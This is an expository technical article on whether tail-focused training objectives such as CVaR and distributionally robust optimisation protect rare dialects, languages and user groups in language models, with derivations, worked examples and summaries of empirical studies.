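# Whether tail-focused training objectives protect rare users and contexts in language models

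## Average training, tail training and who counts as rare

A tail-focused training objective puts extra weight on the cases a model currently handles worst, whereas ordinary training aims for the best average over all the data. Much of a language model's training data is standard English, so the model can reach a good average while giving poor answers to someone who writes in a rare dialect or asks about a little-documented subject. Researchers have proposed two closely related remedies. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over only the worst share of cases, and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains against the least favourable reweighting of the data within set limits. Whether either method protects rare users depends on whether the worst cases come from those users.

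### Loss and the average

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next: 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one tenth. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The loss on a text $x$ of $|x|$ tokens is the mean over its tokens,

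$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Average training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest mean loss over all the training texts. Each text counts equally, so a group of users counts in proportion to how much text it has contributed.

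Suppose 95% of cases come from a majority group and 5% from a minority, and compare two models.

| | Majority loss | Minority loss | Mean over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 3.0 = 2.05 |
| Model B | 1.9 | 4.0 | 0.95 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 4.0 = 2.005 |

Average training selects Model B, although the minority's loss is one nat higher there, because at these proportions a gain for the majority outweighs any harm to the minority up to 19 times as large. An objective computed only on the worst 5% of cases would select Model A if the minority made up that 5%. But the worst 5% may be other cases. If one majority case in ten is garbled text with a loss of 5.0 under either model, the garbled cases are 9.5% of the data. They fill the worst 5% entirely, so the tail objective has the same value for both models.

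A model with enough capacity for both groups doesn't have to trade one off against the other. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained thousands of small models on mixtures of languages and found that a moderate amount of text in other languages improved performance on low-resource languages, those with little text of their own. Larger amounts began to hurt, probably because the models ran out of capacity. Those models had at most 45 million parameters, far fewer than a current chatbot has, so the result shows that the conflict can occur but is only weak evidence of how severe it is today.

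Developers train a model on general text first (pretraining) and then fine-tune it in one or more ways. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on prompts paired with good answers. Preference-based fine-tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and the loss falls as the model raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. Reinforcement learning with a reward model uses a separate model, usually trained on such comparisons, to score any answer. The language model generates answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the tail consists of low rewards instead of high losses.

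### How large the gaps are now

The cleanest comparison for dialect changes only the wording of a question. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested language models on about 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, answered 91.1% correctly in the standard version and 88.0% in the dialect. Its error rate rose from 8.9% to 12.0%, which is about a third more wrong answers. All eight models in that test did worse on the dialect, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. The problems are benchmark items rewritten in dialect, and results may well differ for messages that speakers actually send.

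Results for other dialects vary widely. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) reports an average drop of 2.82% across ten models, using rewrites by human writers. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested open-weight models on words from the dialect of Mainz, in Germany. The models defined 4.24% of the words correctly, compared with 86.89% for English words. A reasoning problem gives models plenty of context for working out an unfamiliar form, which they lack when defining a dialect word on its own.

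*HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026) compared 14 models on 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages. On the multiple-choice and inference items, the five proprietary models scored between 1.9 and 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six higher-resource languages. The open-weight Qwen2.5-72B scored 26.8 points lower. Grouping the three languages hides large differences between them. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, about the same drop as in Chinese or Japanese, but 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

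Two medical experts checked every translated item in *HealMed*, and their corrections changed the Zulu scores by an average of 5.8 points, raising some and lowering others. That is more than the whole gap for the best models. A benchmark built on raw machine translation could therefore create or hide a gap of this size.

The newest large models have nearly closed the gap with English on some tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists each current Claude model's score on Global-MMLU, a translated general-knowledge test, as a percentage of its English score. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%. But the test began as a set of English questions with a strong American slant, so it may not cover what Yoruba speakers want to know.

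*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 220,000 exam questions from native sources in 91 languages and separated widely documented facts about a region from facts that appear mainly in local sources. Four frontier models scored on average 14.5 points lower on the local facts. GPT-5.5 scored 86.1% on the widely documented facts and 72.5% on the local ones. Translating the local questions into English lowered its score further, to 63.4%, so weak command of the languages is unlikely to be the main cause. The boundary between the two classes is somewhat blurred. GPT-5.5 did the sorting, and human annotators agreed with its label in 76% of sampled cases.

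### Rare, badly served and hard

For training purposes, a group is rare when it makes up a small share of the data, even if it has many members. English has nearly half of the world's web addresses, as Daniel Mahler notes in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have few. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but only 0.010% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web and a rough proxy for training data.

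Language models usually serve rare languages worse, but not always. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived from 0 to 1. Average scores correlated strongly with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl (r = 0.86), ranging from 0.29 for Fijian to 0.88 for German. Maltese scored about 0.74 despite making up only 0.003% of pages. Burkert and colleagues suggest that the carefully translated texts and institutional support that come with being an official EU language make up for its small web presence. Low-resource averages also rose from 0.33 to 0.51 between the oldest and newest models in their set, so a tail-focused objective has to beat a baseline that is already improving.

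Some rare groups have no label. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, examine a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors vary across combinations of age and race in a way that can't be seen from either attribute alone. They therefore consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data, without defining groups in advance. For warfarin, they suggest α = 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

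A case can also be hard for any model. Nobody can predict the next digit of a random serial number, so a model's high loss there is no sign of neglect. Wrong answers can be misread in the same way. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compares a prestigious Arabic dialect with a less prestigious one and finds mostly small gaps in favour of the prestigious one. But accuracy peaked at around 66%, and many of the wrong answers in the less prestigious dialect may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than the dialect.

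Raw loss is especially misleading for comparisons across languages, because it depends on the language, the dataset and how the tokeniser splits the text. In Yang's tables, the models' loss per token on reasoning problems machine-translated into Khmer, a language with little training data, was roughly one nat lower than in English. Ranking languages by loss per token would therefore make Khmer look better served than English. A likely reason for the lower loss is that tokenisers split Khmer into many small fragments, each easy to guess from the one before.

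Chang and colleagues dealt with the problem by comparing each model only with a tiny reference model for the same language and tokeniser. For tail training, the more useful reference is the lowest loss any model could achieve on that language or topic. Subtracting an estimate of this minimum from the model's loss gives the baselined loss, which measures how much the model could still improve.

### Four conditions for a benefit

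A tail objective helps a rare group if the group's cases fall in the tail, training on the tail changes the model, the change carries over to new cases from the group, and it appears in the model's behaviour as well as in its loss. If any of these conditions fails, the group gets little or no benefit.

The size of the tail makes it difficult for a small group to dominate it. With α = 0.05 and web text in the proportions of Common Crawl, the tail is 500 times as large as the whole of Tagalog. Even if every Tagalog page were in the tail, 99.8% of it would be something else. In reinforcement learning, the tail also depends on the quirks of the reward model. Yang used ten reward models to score identical answers to the same problems in both dialects, and eight of them gave scores that differed systematically by dialect. On average, the standard version scored higher for programming problems and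 the dialect version scored higher for planning problems. A tail of low rewards could therefore include dialect speakers on one kind of task and leave them out on another.

Some evidence suggests that giving dialect text extra weight would change a model. For nine pretrained models, Yang computed the gradient of the loss on each problem, which determines the direction in which training on that text would shift the parameters. Gradients from two unrelated problems in standard English had a cosine similarity of 0.57, where 1 means the same direction, while gradients from the same problem in the two dialects had a similarity of only 0.35. But randomly deleting 15% of the characters gave 0.36, so part of the divergence may be a response to unfamiliar spelling of any kind, and Yang did not train a model to test the effect. Extra weight also has less effect once a model fits its training data almost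 perfectly, because there is hardly any loss left to reweight. Li and colleagues cite such overfitting as a reason that training on worst-case subpopulations does not scale to deep networks.

Whether an improvement carries over probably depends on what the model was missing for that group. The grammar of a dialect recurs from text to text, so a model that has learned it from some speakers can use it with others. But learning one local fact, such as the name of a regional instrument, does not help a model with the next, and reweighting cannot supply a fact that the data lack. Romanou and colleagues found questions that models missed in both the original language and English, and these were concentrated in particular countries. For such questions, more text from those countries looks like a better remedy than a new objective.

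Lower loss does not necessarily mean better answers. Across Yang's nine pretrained models, loss was about 0.56 nats per token higher on the dialect versions of the problems than on the standard ones, and deleting 15% of the characters raised it even more. But when the fine-tuned versions of these models answered the problems, the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while no form of typing noise lowered it by more than 1.23. Loss on dialect text therefore captures only part of what makes the models answer dialect speakers less well, and a training run that reduced that loss to the level of standard English could still leave a gap in accuracy.

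## How CVaR equals training against a worst-case reweighting

A tail objective can help a rare group only if the group's cases fall in the tail. For CVaR at tail share α, the tail is the α share of cases with the highest loss, and CVaR is the mean loss over those cases. With 1,000 training texts and α = 0.05, it is the mean loss on the 50 texts the model predicts worst. At α = 1, CVaR equals the ordinary average loss, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the single highest loss.

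CVaR comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, used it to choose portfolios whose worst losses are small on average. They index CVaR by the share of cases outside the tail, so their level of 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05.

### Three forms of the same number

Sort the losses of $n$ cases from highest to lowest, $\ell_{(1)} \ge \ell_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge \ell_{(n)}$. If $\alpha n$ is a whole number, then

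$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} \ell_{(i)}.$$

When α times the number of cases is not a whole number, the case at the boundary counts in part. With 25 cases and α = 0.1, the tail holds 2.5 cases, so the two worst count fully and the third-worst counts half. Rockafellar and Uryasev first avoided this complication by assuming a continuous distribution of losses. Their follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, also covers finite samples.

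Their main result in the first paper was a formula that needs no sorting. It introduces a threshold η and counts only the part of each loss above it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\eta)_+\right\},$$

where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Raising η by a small amount increases the first term by that amount. It also shrinks the second term, by the same amount times the number of losses above η divided by $\alpha n$. The total therefore falls as long as more than $\alpha n$ losses lie above η and rises once fewer do. The minimum lies at the edge of the tail, where the expression equals η plus the tail's mean excess over η, which is the tail's mean loss.

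The third form is a contest with an adversary, who sees the losses and then chooses a weight $q_i$ for each case:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le \frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i=1.$$

Average training gives every case a weight of $1/n$, so under the cap the adversary can multiply a case's weight by at most 1/α. CVaR is therefore a form of DRO whose uncertainty set contains every reweighting within the cap.

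Moving weight from a case with a lower loss to one with a higher loss always raises the weighted loss, so the adversary gives the maximum weight, $1/(\alpha n)$, to the case with the highest loss, then to the next highest, and so on. The total weight of 1 runs out after $\alpha n$ cases, so the reweighted loss is the mean loss over the worst $\alpha n$ cases.

A short chain of inequalities ties this to the threshold formula. For any permitted weights and any η,

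$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i = \eta+\sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\eta)\ \le\ \eta+\sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\ \le\ \eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+ .$$

The equality holds because the weights sum to 1. The first inequality drops negative terms, and the second replaces each weight with the cap. So the weighted loss under any allowed reweighting is at most the threshold expression, for every η. If η is at the edge of the tail and the adversary puts as much weight as allowed on the worst cases, then no weight lies on losses below η and every case above η is at the cap. Both inequalities are then equalities, so the maximum over weights equals the minimum over η.

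This equality holds for any fixed model. To train one, a developer can minimise the threshold expression over the parameters θ and η together. The expression is an average over cases, so ordinary gradient methods apply. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that when the loss is convex in θ, the joint problem is convex too, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless applies the expression to language models, using rewards with the signs reversed so that the tail contains the lowest rewards.

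### What a training step does

By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of a maximum is the gradient of the expression inside it with the maximising choice held fixed. If $q^*$ denotes the adversary's choice, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\sum_{i} q_i^{*}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i .$$

When several weightings tie for the worst case, each gives a valid subgradient. One step of CVaR training is one step of average training on the tail alone, so a case just below the cut-off contributes nothing. Each step changes the losses, so the program then ranks the cases again, and a case that the model has learned drops out of the tail.

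Some methods smooth the jump in weight at the cut-off. In *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), the weight rises along an S-shaped curve as the loss passes the threshold, and each case's gradient is still its ordinary gradient times that weight. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) smooths the kink in $(z)_+$ and suggests reducing the smoothing as training proceeds. The change to the objective can be kept small. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyse a smoothed version that differs from CVaR by at most λ log(1/α), where λ is the smoothing strength. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.03 nats.

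### The guarantee for groups of sufficient size

Let a group contain $m$ of the $n$ cases, with $m \ge \alpha n$. Give each member a weight of $1/m$ and everyone else zero. These weights sum to 1, and $1/m \le 1/(\alpha n)$, so the adversary could have chosen them. The reweighted loss under this choice is the group's mean loss. CVaR is the maximum over all permitted choices, so

$$\text{mean loss of the group} \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha .$$

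The proof uses no group labels, so it applies simultaneously to every group with a share of at least α, including overlapping groups and groups nobody has thought of. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, accordingly describe CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of that size.

The inequality also holds for a model trained without a tail objective, but training on CVaR can lower the ceiling. The ceiling applies to the group's mean loss, so individual members may have much higher losses. It covers only the data on which CVaR was computed, and does not by itself limit the group's mean loss on new cases.

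For a group with a share $p$ below α, the bound is weaker. The adversary can give its members at most a fraction $p/\alpha$ of the total weight. If losses are never negative, the group's mean loss is therefore at most $(\alpha/p)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$. A group half the size of the tail could have a mean loss of twice the CVaR. For Tagalog's share of Common Crawl and α = 0.05, the factor is 500, so the bound gives no protection in practice.

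Lowering α to 0.0001 would formally cover Tagalog, but the tail would then be the 1 in 10,000 texts with the highest loss, and these may well be garbled or mislabelled. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, attribute much of DRO's poor performance to its sensitivity to such outliers.

### A hundred prompts

Suppose a model has answered 100 prompts. Ten come from speakers of a rare dialect and have a loss of 2 each. Ten common prompts are hard and have a loss of 3 each, and the other 80 common prompts have a loss of 0.5 each. The average loss is (10 × 2 + 10 × 3 + 80 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.9.

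| Tail share α | CVaR | Dialect's share of the total weight | Dialect's loss (2) below CVaR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10% | no |
| 0.3 | 1.83 | 33% | no |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 50% | yes |
| 0.15 | 2.67 | 33% | yes |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 0% | yes |

At α = 0.1, the ten hard common prompts fill the tail, so CVaR is 3 and the dialect gets no weight. The guarantee still holds because the dialect's loss of 2 is less than 3. That loss could rise to 2.9 without changing the objective.

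At α = 0.2 the tail contains both sets of ten, and CVaR is (10 × 3 + 10 × 2) / 20 = 2.5. Each dialect prompt now has five times its original weight. With η = 2, the threshold formula gives the same value, 2 + (10 × 1) / 20 = 2.5. At α = 0.15 the tail has room for only five of the ten dialect prompts. All ten have the same loss, so the adversary can spread that weight over all of them, at half the cap each.

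The dialect has a 10% share, so the guarantee covers it only when α is 0.1 or less. With these numbers, its loss happens to be below CVaR at α = 0.2, but it is above CVaR at α = 0.3. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the dialect at the setting that gives it the most weight, and at α = 0.1, the largest value with a guarantee, the dialect gets no weight.

Whether training ever focuses on the dialect prompts depends on why the common prompts are hard. If the model can learn the common prompts, their loss falls below 2, the dialect prompts become the worst cases, and training shifts to them. If the loss of 3 is close to the lowest that any model could achieve, the common prompts stay in the tail and training never shifts to the dialect prompts.

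### When the bound is loose

In the example, the bound on the dialect's loss is 3 and its actual loss is 2. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, explain that such a bound is close to the true loss when losses vary much more between groups than within them. The example doesn't meet this condition, because losses on the common prompts range from 0.5 to 3, a wider spread than the gap between the mean losses of the dialect (2) and the common prompts (0.78).

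Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, built a small regression problem that shows this failure. A minority of 15% of the points lies to the left of zero and follows one line exactly. The other 85% lies to the right and follows a different line with heavy random noise. The model is a single line through the origin, so it has to compromise between the two groups. Average training fits the majority's line, with a mean absolute error of 1 on the left and about 0.8 on the right. Training with a worst-case objective also fits the minority poorly, because the adversary puts most of its weight on the majority points that noise has pushed far from the line.

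They fix this by averaging out the noise before ranking. For each input, they take the expected loss over the outputs that could have accompanied it, then compute CVaR on those expected losses. The bound still holds for groups defined by their inputs, and it is never looser than before. Suppose that in the example of the hundred prompts, only chance separates the hard common prompts from the easy ones. Every common prompt then has an expected loss of 0.78, and the dialect prompts, with an expected loss of 2, fill the tail at α = 0.1. CVaR drops from 3 to 2, which is exactly the dialect's loss.

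The averaging requires several outputs for the same input, such as answers from several annotators. When these are missing, Duchi and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses and estimate each input's expected loss from its neighbours. The basic version also assumes that the same input leads to the same distribution of outputs in every group. This assumption can fail for language, because a word or a question may mean different things to different speakers.

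Under more favourable conditions, CVaR training identifies the neglected group without group labels. Duchi and Namkoong analyse the task of choosing one point to represent several hidden populations, each scattered equally around its own centre. Average training selects the mean of the centres, weighted by population size. As α approaches zero, CVaR training selects the point that minimises the distance to the farthest centre. Because the noise is the same for every population, the highest losses come from the population farthest from the chosen point.

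### Chi-square DRO and other divergences

CVaR limits the weight of each case separately. Other forms of DRO limit the total departure from the original weights. Chi-square DRO measures it by

$$D_{\chi^2}(q)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(nq_i-1)^2\le\rho,$$

where $nq_i$ is the multiple of its original weight that case $i$ receives, and ρ is the adversary's budget. Levy and colleagues give its threshold form as

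$$\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}\right\}.$$

The adversary's weights are proportional to $(\ell_i-\eta)_+$, so they grow with the loss, whereas CVaR gives every case in the tail the same weight. The multiples for the hundred prompts are as follows.

| Objective | Easy common (loss 0.5) | Dialect (loss 2) | Hard common (loss 3) | Reweighted loss |
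|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.50 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.5 | 0.52 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.73 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 2 | 0.04 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 2.56 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.00 |

With a small budget ρ, every case keeps some weight, and the dialect's weight more than doubles. Small changes in ρ change the weights only slightly, so ρ doesn't need to be chosen as precisely as α. But a budget of 4.5 again gives the dialect zero weight.

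Chi-square DRO also has a coverage guarantee. Spreading all the weight evenly over a group with share $p$ gives a divergence of ½(1/p − 1), so a budget of that size (4.5 for a 10% group) covers the group. The same budget admits every reweighting that CVaR allows at α = p, so the chi-square bound is at least as high as the CVaR bound. Zhai and colleagues also state this ordering, but with a budget of ½(1/p − 1)² (40.5 for a 10% group), equivalent to the one in Hashimoto and colleagues. For groups smaller than half the data, this larger budget exceeds what the guarantee requires, and the excess loosens the bound. With a budget of 40.5, the adversary could put about 90% of the weight on 1% of the prompts.

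Duchi and Namkoong place CVaR and chi-square DRO in one family with a parameter $k$. The threshold form raises the excess loss to the power $k/(k-1)$ before averaging. At $k=2$ the power is 2, which gives chi-square DRO. As $k$ goes to infinity the power approaches 1, which gives CVaR. As $k$ falls towards 1 the divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which weights grow exponentially with the loss. A few very high losses can then dominate the average, and with heavy-tailed losses the worst-case loss is infinite.

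A low $k$ also needs more data. In Duchi and Namkoong's analysis, the error from a finite sample shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ for chi-square DRO, but only as $n^{-1/3}$ at $k=1.5$. Halving the error takes about four times as much data for chi-square DRO and eight times as much at $k=1.5$.

Each objective in the family is equivalent to a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different tail shares, but Duchi and Namkoong found it hard to say precisely which group sizes a given ρ protects. CVaR is easier to interpret because α is the size of the smallest group covered. All of these objectives give up some average performance. In one of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, with 100 training points, training on the average loss did best on data like the training set and the most robust objective did worst. The order reversed once the test data shifted far enough.

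### Estimating the tail from small batches

A language model trains on a small batch of texts at a time, and finding the worst 5% of the whole dataset would mean recomputing every loss before each step. The usual shortcut is to take the gradient on only the worst α share of each batch. Levy and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which trains on the highest $k$ losses in a batch, is essentially the same estimator.

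The shortcut underestimates CVaR on average. In the threshold form, each batch gets the η that minimises its own value, and the average of these minima can't exceed the average value with a single η for all batches. Levy and colleagues show that for losses between 0 and $B$ the shortfall is at most of order $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $n$ is now the batch size. Two-valued losses, such as right or wrong, come close to this limit. If losses spread smoothly around the cut-off, the shortfall shrinks faster, as $1/n$.

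If we draw batches of ten from the hundred prompts with replacement and set α = 0.1, the tail of each batch is its single worst prompt. That prompt is a hard common one in 65% of batches, a dialect prompt in 24% and an easy one in 11%. The batch estimate of CVaR averages 2.49, although the true value is 3. The dialect receives 24% of the training weight, whereas exact CVaR would give it none. With batches of 100, it would receive about 12%. Sampling error thus spreads weight to cases just outside the tail, which happens to benefit the dialect here. It also means that two training runs with the same α but different batch sizes optimize different objectives.

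Once α is below $1/n$, lowering it further has no effect, because the tail can't be smaller than one text. In a batch of 32 with α = 0.01, the worst text is in the true worst 1% only 28% of the time, so 72% of steps train on a text outside the intended tail.

Training η alongside the model avoids this bias. The program uses η as a running threshold and trains only on texts whose loss is above it, each with 1/α times the usual gradient. At α = 0.05, each text above the threshold raises η by 19 small steps and each text below lowers it by one, so η settles where 5% of texts lie above it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) relies on the same property to get unbiased estimates in preference learning. The drawback is noise, since a few texts carry very large gradients. In Levy and colleagues' worst-case analysis, the number of gradient evaluations grows as 1/α² for this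 method and as 1/α for the best possible one, a factor of 20 at α = 0.05.

They also propose an estimator that achieves the better rate, up to logarithmic factors, by combining many small batches with an occasional large one. In their experiments, it was slower than using plain batches because its gradients varied too much.

Reinforcement learning has both problems. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) gives a bias of order $1/\sqrt n$ when the cut-off is estimated from $n$ sampled outcomes, so halving the bias can take four times the samples. The samples also take a lot of computation, because the model has to generate each answer before it can be scored. As *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) observes, naive sampling discards every answer outside the tail, which at α = 0.05 is 19 answers out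 of 20. One way to waste fewer is to sample more often from the tail and correct for the oversampling, as *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) does for general CVaR problems.

Errors in the losses can affect CVaR more than the average. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses the fact that CVaR can change by up to 1/α times the average change in the losses, so an average error of 0.01 can move CVaR by 0.2 at α = 0.05. Small groups are especially exposed when the objective ranks group estimates instead of single texts. *CVaR anchor regression* ranks environments by their squared mean error, and an estimate from $n_e$ samples is too high by $\sigma^2/n_e$ on average, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within the environment. A small or noisy group can therefore enter the tail because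 of estimation error alone.

The batch shortcut worked much better in Levy and colleagues' experiments than the worst-case bounds suggest. They used features from pretrained image networks to train linear classifiers on two datasets, one with 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones, and the other ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. With a variant of chi-square DRO, batches of 50 or more came within 2% of the best training value on both datasets, while batches of ten did so only on ImageNet. Training with moderate batches took 9 to 36 times less computation than using the whole dataset at each step.

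The typed digits were a rare group, at about 1% of the data. The DRO objectives reduced loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with average training, but improved its accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by about four points on the ten worst classes and fell by about one point on average across all classes. However, Levy and colleagues tuned the objectives for the hardest subgroup, so these gains depended on knowing which images belonged to it.

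## When the tail is made of single examples

Most training data carry no record of who wrote each text, so a tail objective can only rank single examples by their loss and train on the worst, whoever they come from. Hashimoto and colleagues argue for doing this on the grounds that people tend to stop using a system that serves them badly. If the developer retrains the system on data from the users who remain, the badly served group becomes a smaller share of the training data. Training on average loss then gives that group less weight, and its loss rises further.

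### How average training can drive a group away

Let $N_k(t)$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$. The model of the feedback is

$$N_k(t+1)=N_k(t)\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta_t)\big)+b_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the group's mean loss under the current model, ν is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The developer retrains the model on the current users in every round.

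In one of their examples, one group of users wants the answer −1 and another, equally large, wants +1. The model gives everyone the same number θ, and a user's loss is the squared distance from θ to the answer they want. Each round, a fraction $e^{-R}$ of users with loss $R$ stays. With equal groups, average training chooses θ = 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37% of each group stays. But this balance is unstable. If one group is 1% above its balanced size and the other 1% below, average training moves θ to 0.01, which makes the larger group slightly more likely to stay. After one round the imbalance is 1.1%, and it keeps growing by about 10% a round until the model serves one group perfectly. Newcomers from the other group still arrive, but 98% leave after one round.

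CVaR gives the opposite result if α is no larger than the smaller group's share. CVaR then equals the larger of the two groups' losses, which is lowest at θ = 0 regardless of group size. Both groups keep 37% of their users, and a 1% imbalance shrinks to 0.37% in one round.

No single answer can satisfy both groups in this example, but a group can lose out even when one model could serve both. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classification task in which one rule works well for both groups, while the best rule for either group alone does no better than chance on the other. The groups started out equal in size and accuracy. When the model was trained on average loss, whichever group had become smaller by chance lost accuracy quickly after about 300 rounds in most runs. Under DRO, that group's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

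The feedback model also determines how well the system has to serve a group to keep it. Suppose 20% of newcomers belong to the group and no group keeps more than 70% of its users from one round to the next. If the group starts with more than 10% of all users, its share stays above 10% as long as at least 40% of its members stay each round. A low enough worst-case loss ensures this, but Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

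Their remedy is chi-square DRO with a simplification. Instead of setting the adversary's budget, the developer fixes the threshold η and minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2 .$$

As in ordinary chi-square DRO, only examples with a loss above η count, and each is weighted in proportion to its excess loss. The developer can try several values of η, and for convex losses a binary search finds the best one.

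The feedback loop requires a system that learns from its own users. A language model's pretraining text comes mainly from the web, and people don't delete their web pages when they stop using a chatbot. The argument therefore applies more directly to fine-tuning on conversations and ratings.

### Autocomplete in two dialects

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the remedy on autocomplete for tweets. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African American English and Standard American English. Their models were bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it. They set the share of African American English in the training data at five levels from 10% to 90%, and at each level they trained one model with average training and one with DRO.

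Hashimoto and colleagues then recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, using a keyboard with one of the ten models behind it, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. Running the real feedback loop would have been too expensive, so Hashimoto and colleagues simulated it by feeding the survey answers into the model above.

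In the simulation, DRO raised median satisfaction in the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English. A group with $b$ new users per round and constant retention ν settles at $b/(1-\nu)$ users, so a lasting rise from 0.70 to 0.85 would double the minority group's eventual size.

People gave the ratings, but each combination of dialect and model had only 50 ratings. The researchers assigned participants to a dialect whether or not they spoke it, so the survey measures how well the keyboard handled each kind of text and is weaker evidence of what speakers of the dialect would do. Participants' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. Average loss doesn't capture that preference, so part of the gain in satisfaction may have come from an unintended feature of the DRO models.

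Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using DRO for decisions such as loans or university admissions. The high-loss minority it picks out may differ from the demographic groups known to suffer discrimination.

### High loss also marks bad data

A sample can have a high loss because it is in a neglected dialect or because its label is wrong. *DomainPilot* (2026), which proposes a way to choose fine-tuning data, lists four things that the loss on a single sample mixes together: novelty, noise, the difficulty of the domain and the instability of short texts. The last matters for dialect because much informal writing is short. If token losses were independent, the standard deviation of the mean loss would be five times as large for a 20-token message as for a 500-token page, so short messages would enter the tail more often by chance.

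Classical robust statistics deals with outliers by discarding the examples that fit worst, whereas DRO gives those examples more weight. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. Zhai and colleagues studied this question on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend within two years. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases and measured its accuracy for four overlapping groups defined by race and sex.

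Both CVaR and chi-square DRO did worse than training on the average loss, on average and for the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Their training and test losses still fell steadily, so Zhai and colleagues rule out a failure of the optimiser. They then trained a model on the average loss, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this four more times with a fresh model, removing 1,000 examples in total. DRO was stable and accurate on the remaining data. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, both DRO methods again got much worse, while training on the average loss got only slightly worse.

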